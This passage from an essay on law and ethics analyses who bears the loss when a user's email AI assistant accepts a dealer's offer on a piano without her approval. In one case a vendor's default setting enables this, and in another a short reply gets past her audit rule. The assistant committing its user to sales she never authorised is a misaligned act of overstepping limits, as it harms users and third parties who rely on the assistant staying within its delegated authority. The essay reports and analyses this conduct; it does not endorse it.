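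But Ruth knew that she had stopped reading, and she had a fair chance to prevent the error by closing the laptop and leaving the piano until morning. Her sister should be able to recover the whole $1,500 from Ruth, since she trusted Ruth and never dealt with the vendor. Ruth should then be able to recover part of it from the vendor. The law makes that difficult, because vendors' contracts tend to make users responsible for what their assistants do. Ruth comes closest to being a moral crumple zone in this version, though she is partly at fault.

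Law and ethics differ most when the assistant sends a message because of the vendor's default setting. Suppose an update lets the assistant accept offers on its own, and the vendor mentions this only in a long list of changes. Mateescu, in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, argues that people must be able to decide which activities they delegate. On this view, authority that comes from default settings or a broad agreement to the terms isn't legitimate. Ruth never decided to let her assistant sell things, so she bears little blame, except for not reading the release notes.

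The dealer can still hold her to the sale, because he had no way of knowing about her settings. That is fair, since he is even less to blame than she is. The injustice comes when Ruth tries to get the $3,000 back. In California the vendor couldn't argue in its defense that the assistant acted autonomously, but it could still point to its terms of service. She could complain to the FTC that the vendor had misled her about what the assistant would do, but that wouldn't get her the money. The vendor ought to pay both sisters, fix the setting and warn other users, whose assistants may have been accepting offers too.

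A default setting should be judged by whether it gives the assistant new power to make commitments in Ruth's name, and whether the vendor made that clear before it took effect. Defaults can be useful, since an automated reviewer that the vendor switches on may catch more errors than she would.

Finally, suppose Ruth had a sound audit plan. Her email software held every message that contained a sum of money until she approved it, and her Friday samples had turned up no more errors than she expected. But the dealer wrote that he could "do six for it", and the assistant replied, "That works, thank you." The reply contained no sum and went to a known contact, so the software let it through.

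Ruth isn't to blame for this. She knew some errors would get past her rules, but she had limited the assistant's authority, tested the limits and put her effort where the risk was greatest. The vendor may not be to blame either, if the assistant was as accurate as the vendor had claimed. This is a responsibility gap, although a much smaller one than Matthias described. We still know who has to settle things with the dealer and what Ruth has to do next. She should tell her sister, change the rule so that it also holds replies to any message that mentions a price or an offer, and search the sent folder for other deals that got through the same way. If she needs the assistant's logs to work out what happened, the vendor should provide them.

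The law would probably leave the $1,500 loss with Ruth's sister, since Ruth took reasonable care. That is fair if Ruth had told her sister that an AI system would handle some of the email about the piano, and her sister had been happy to save them both the trouble. If Ruth never mentioned it, she saved her own time by risking her sister's money, and she should pay her back even though the plan was good.
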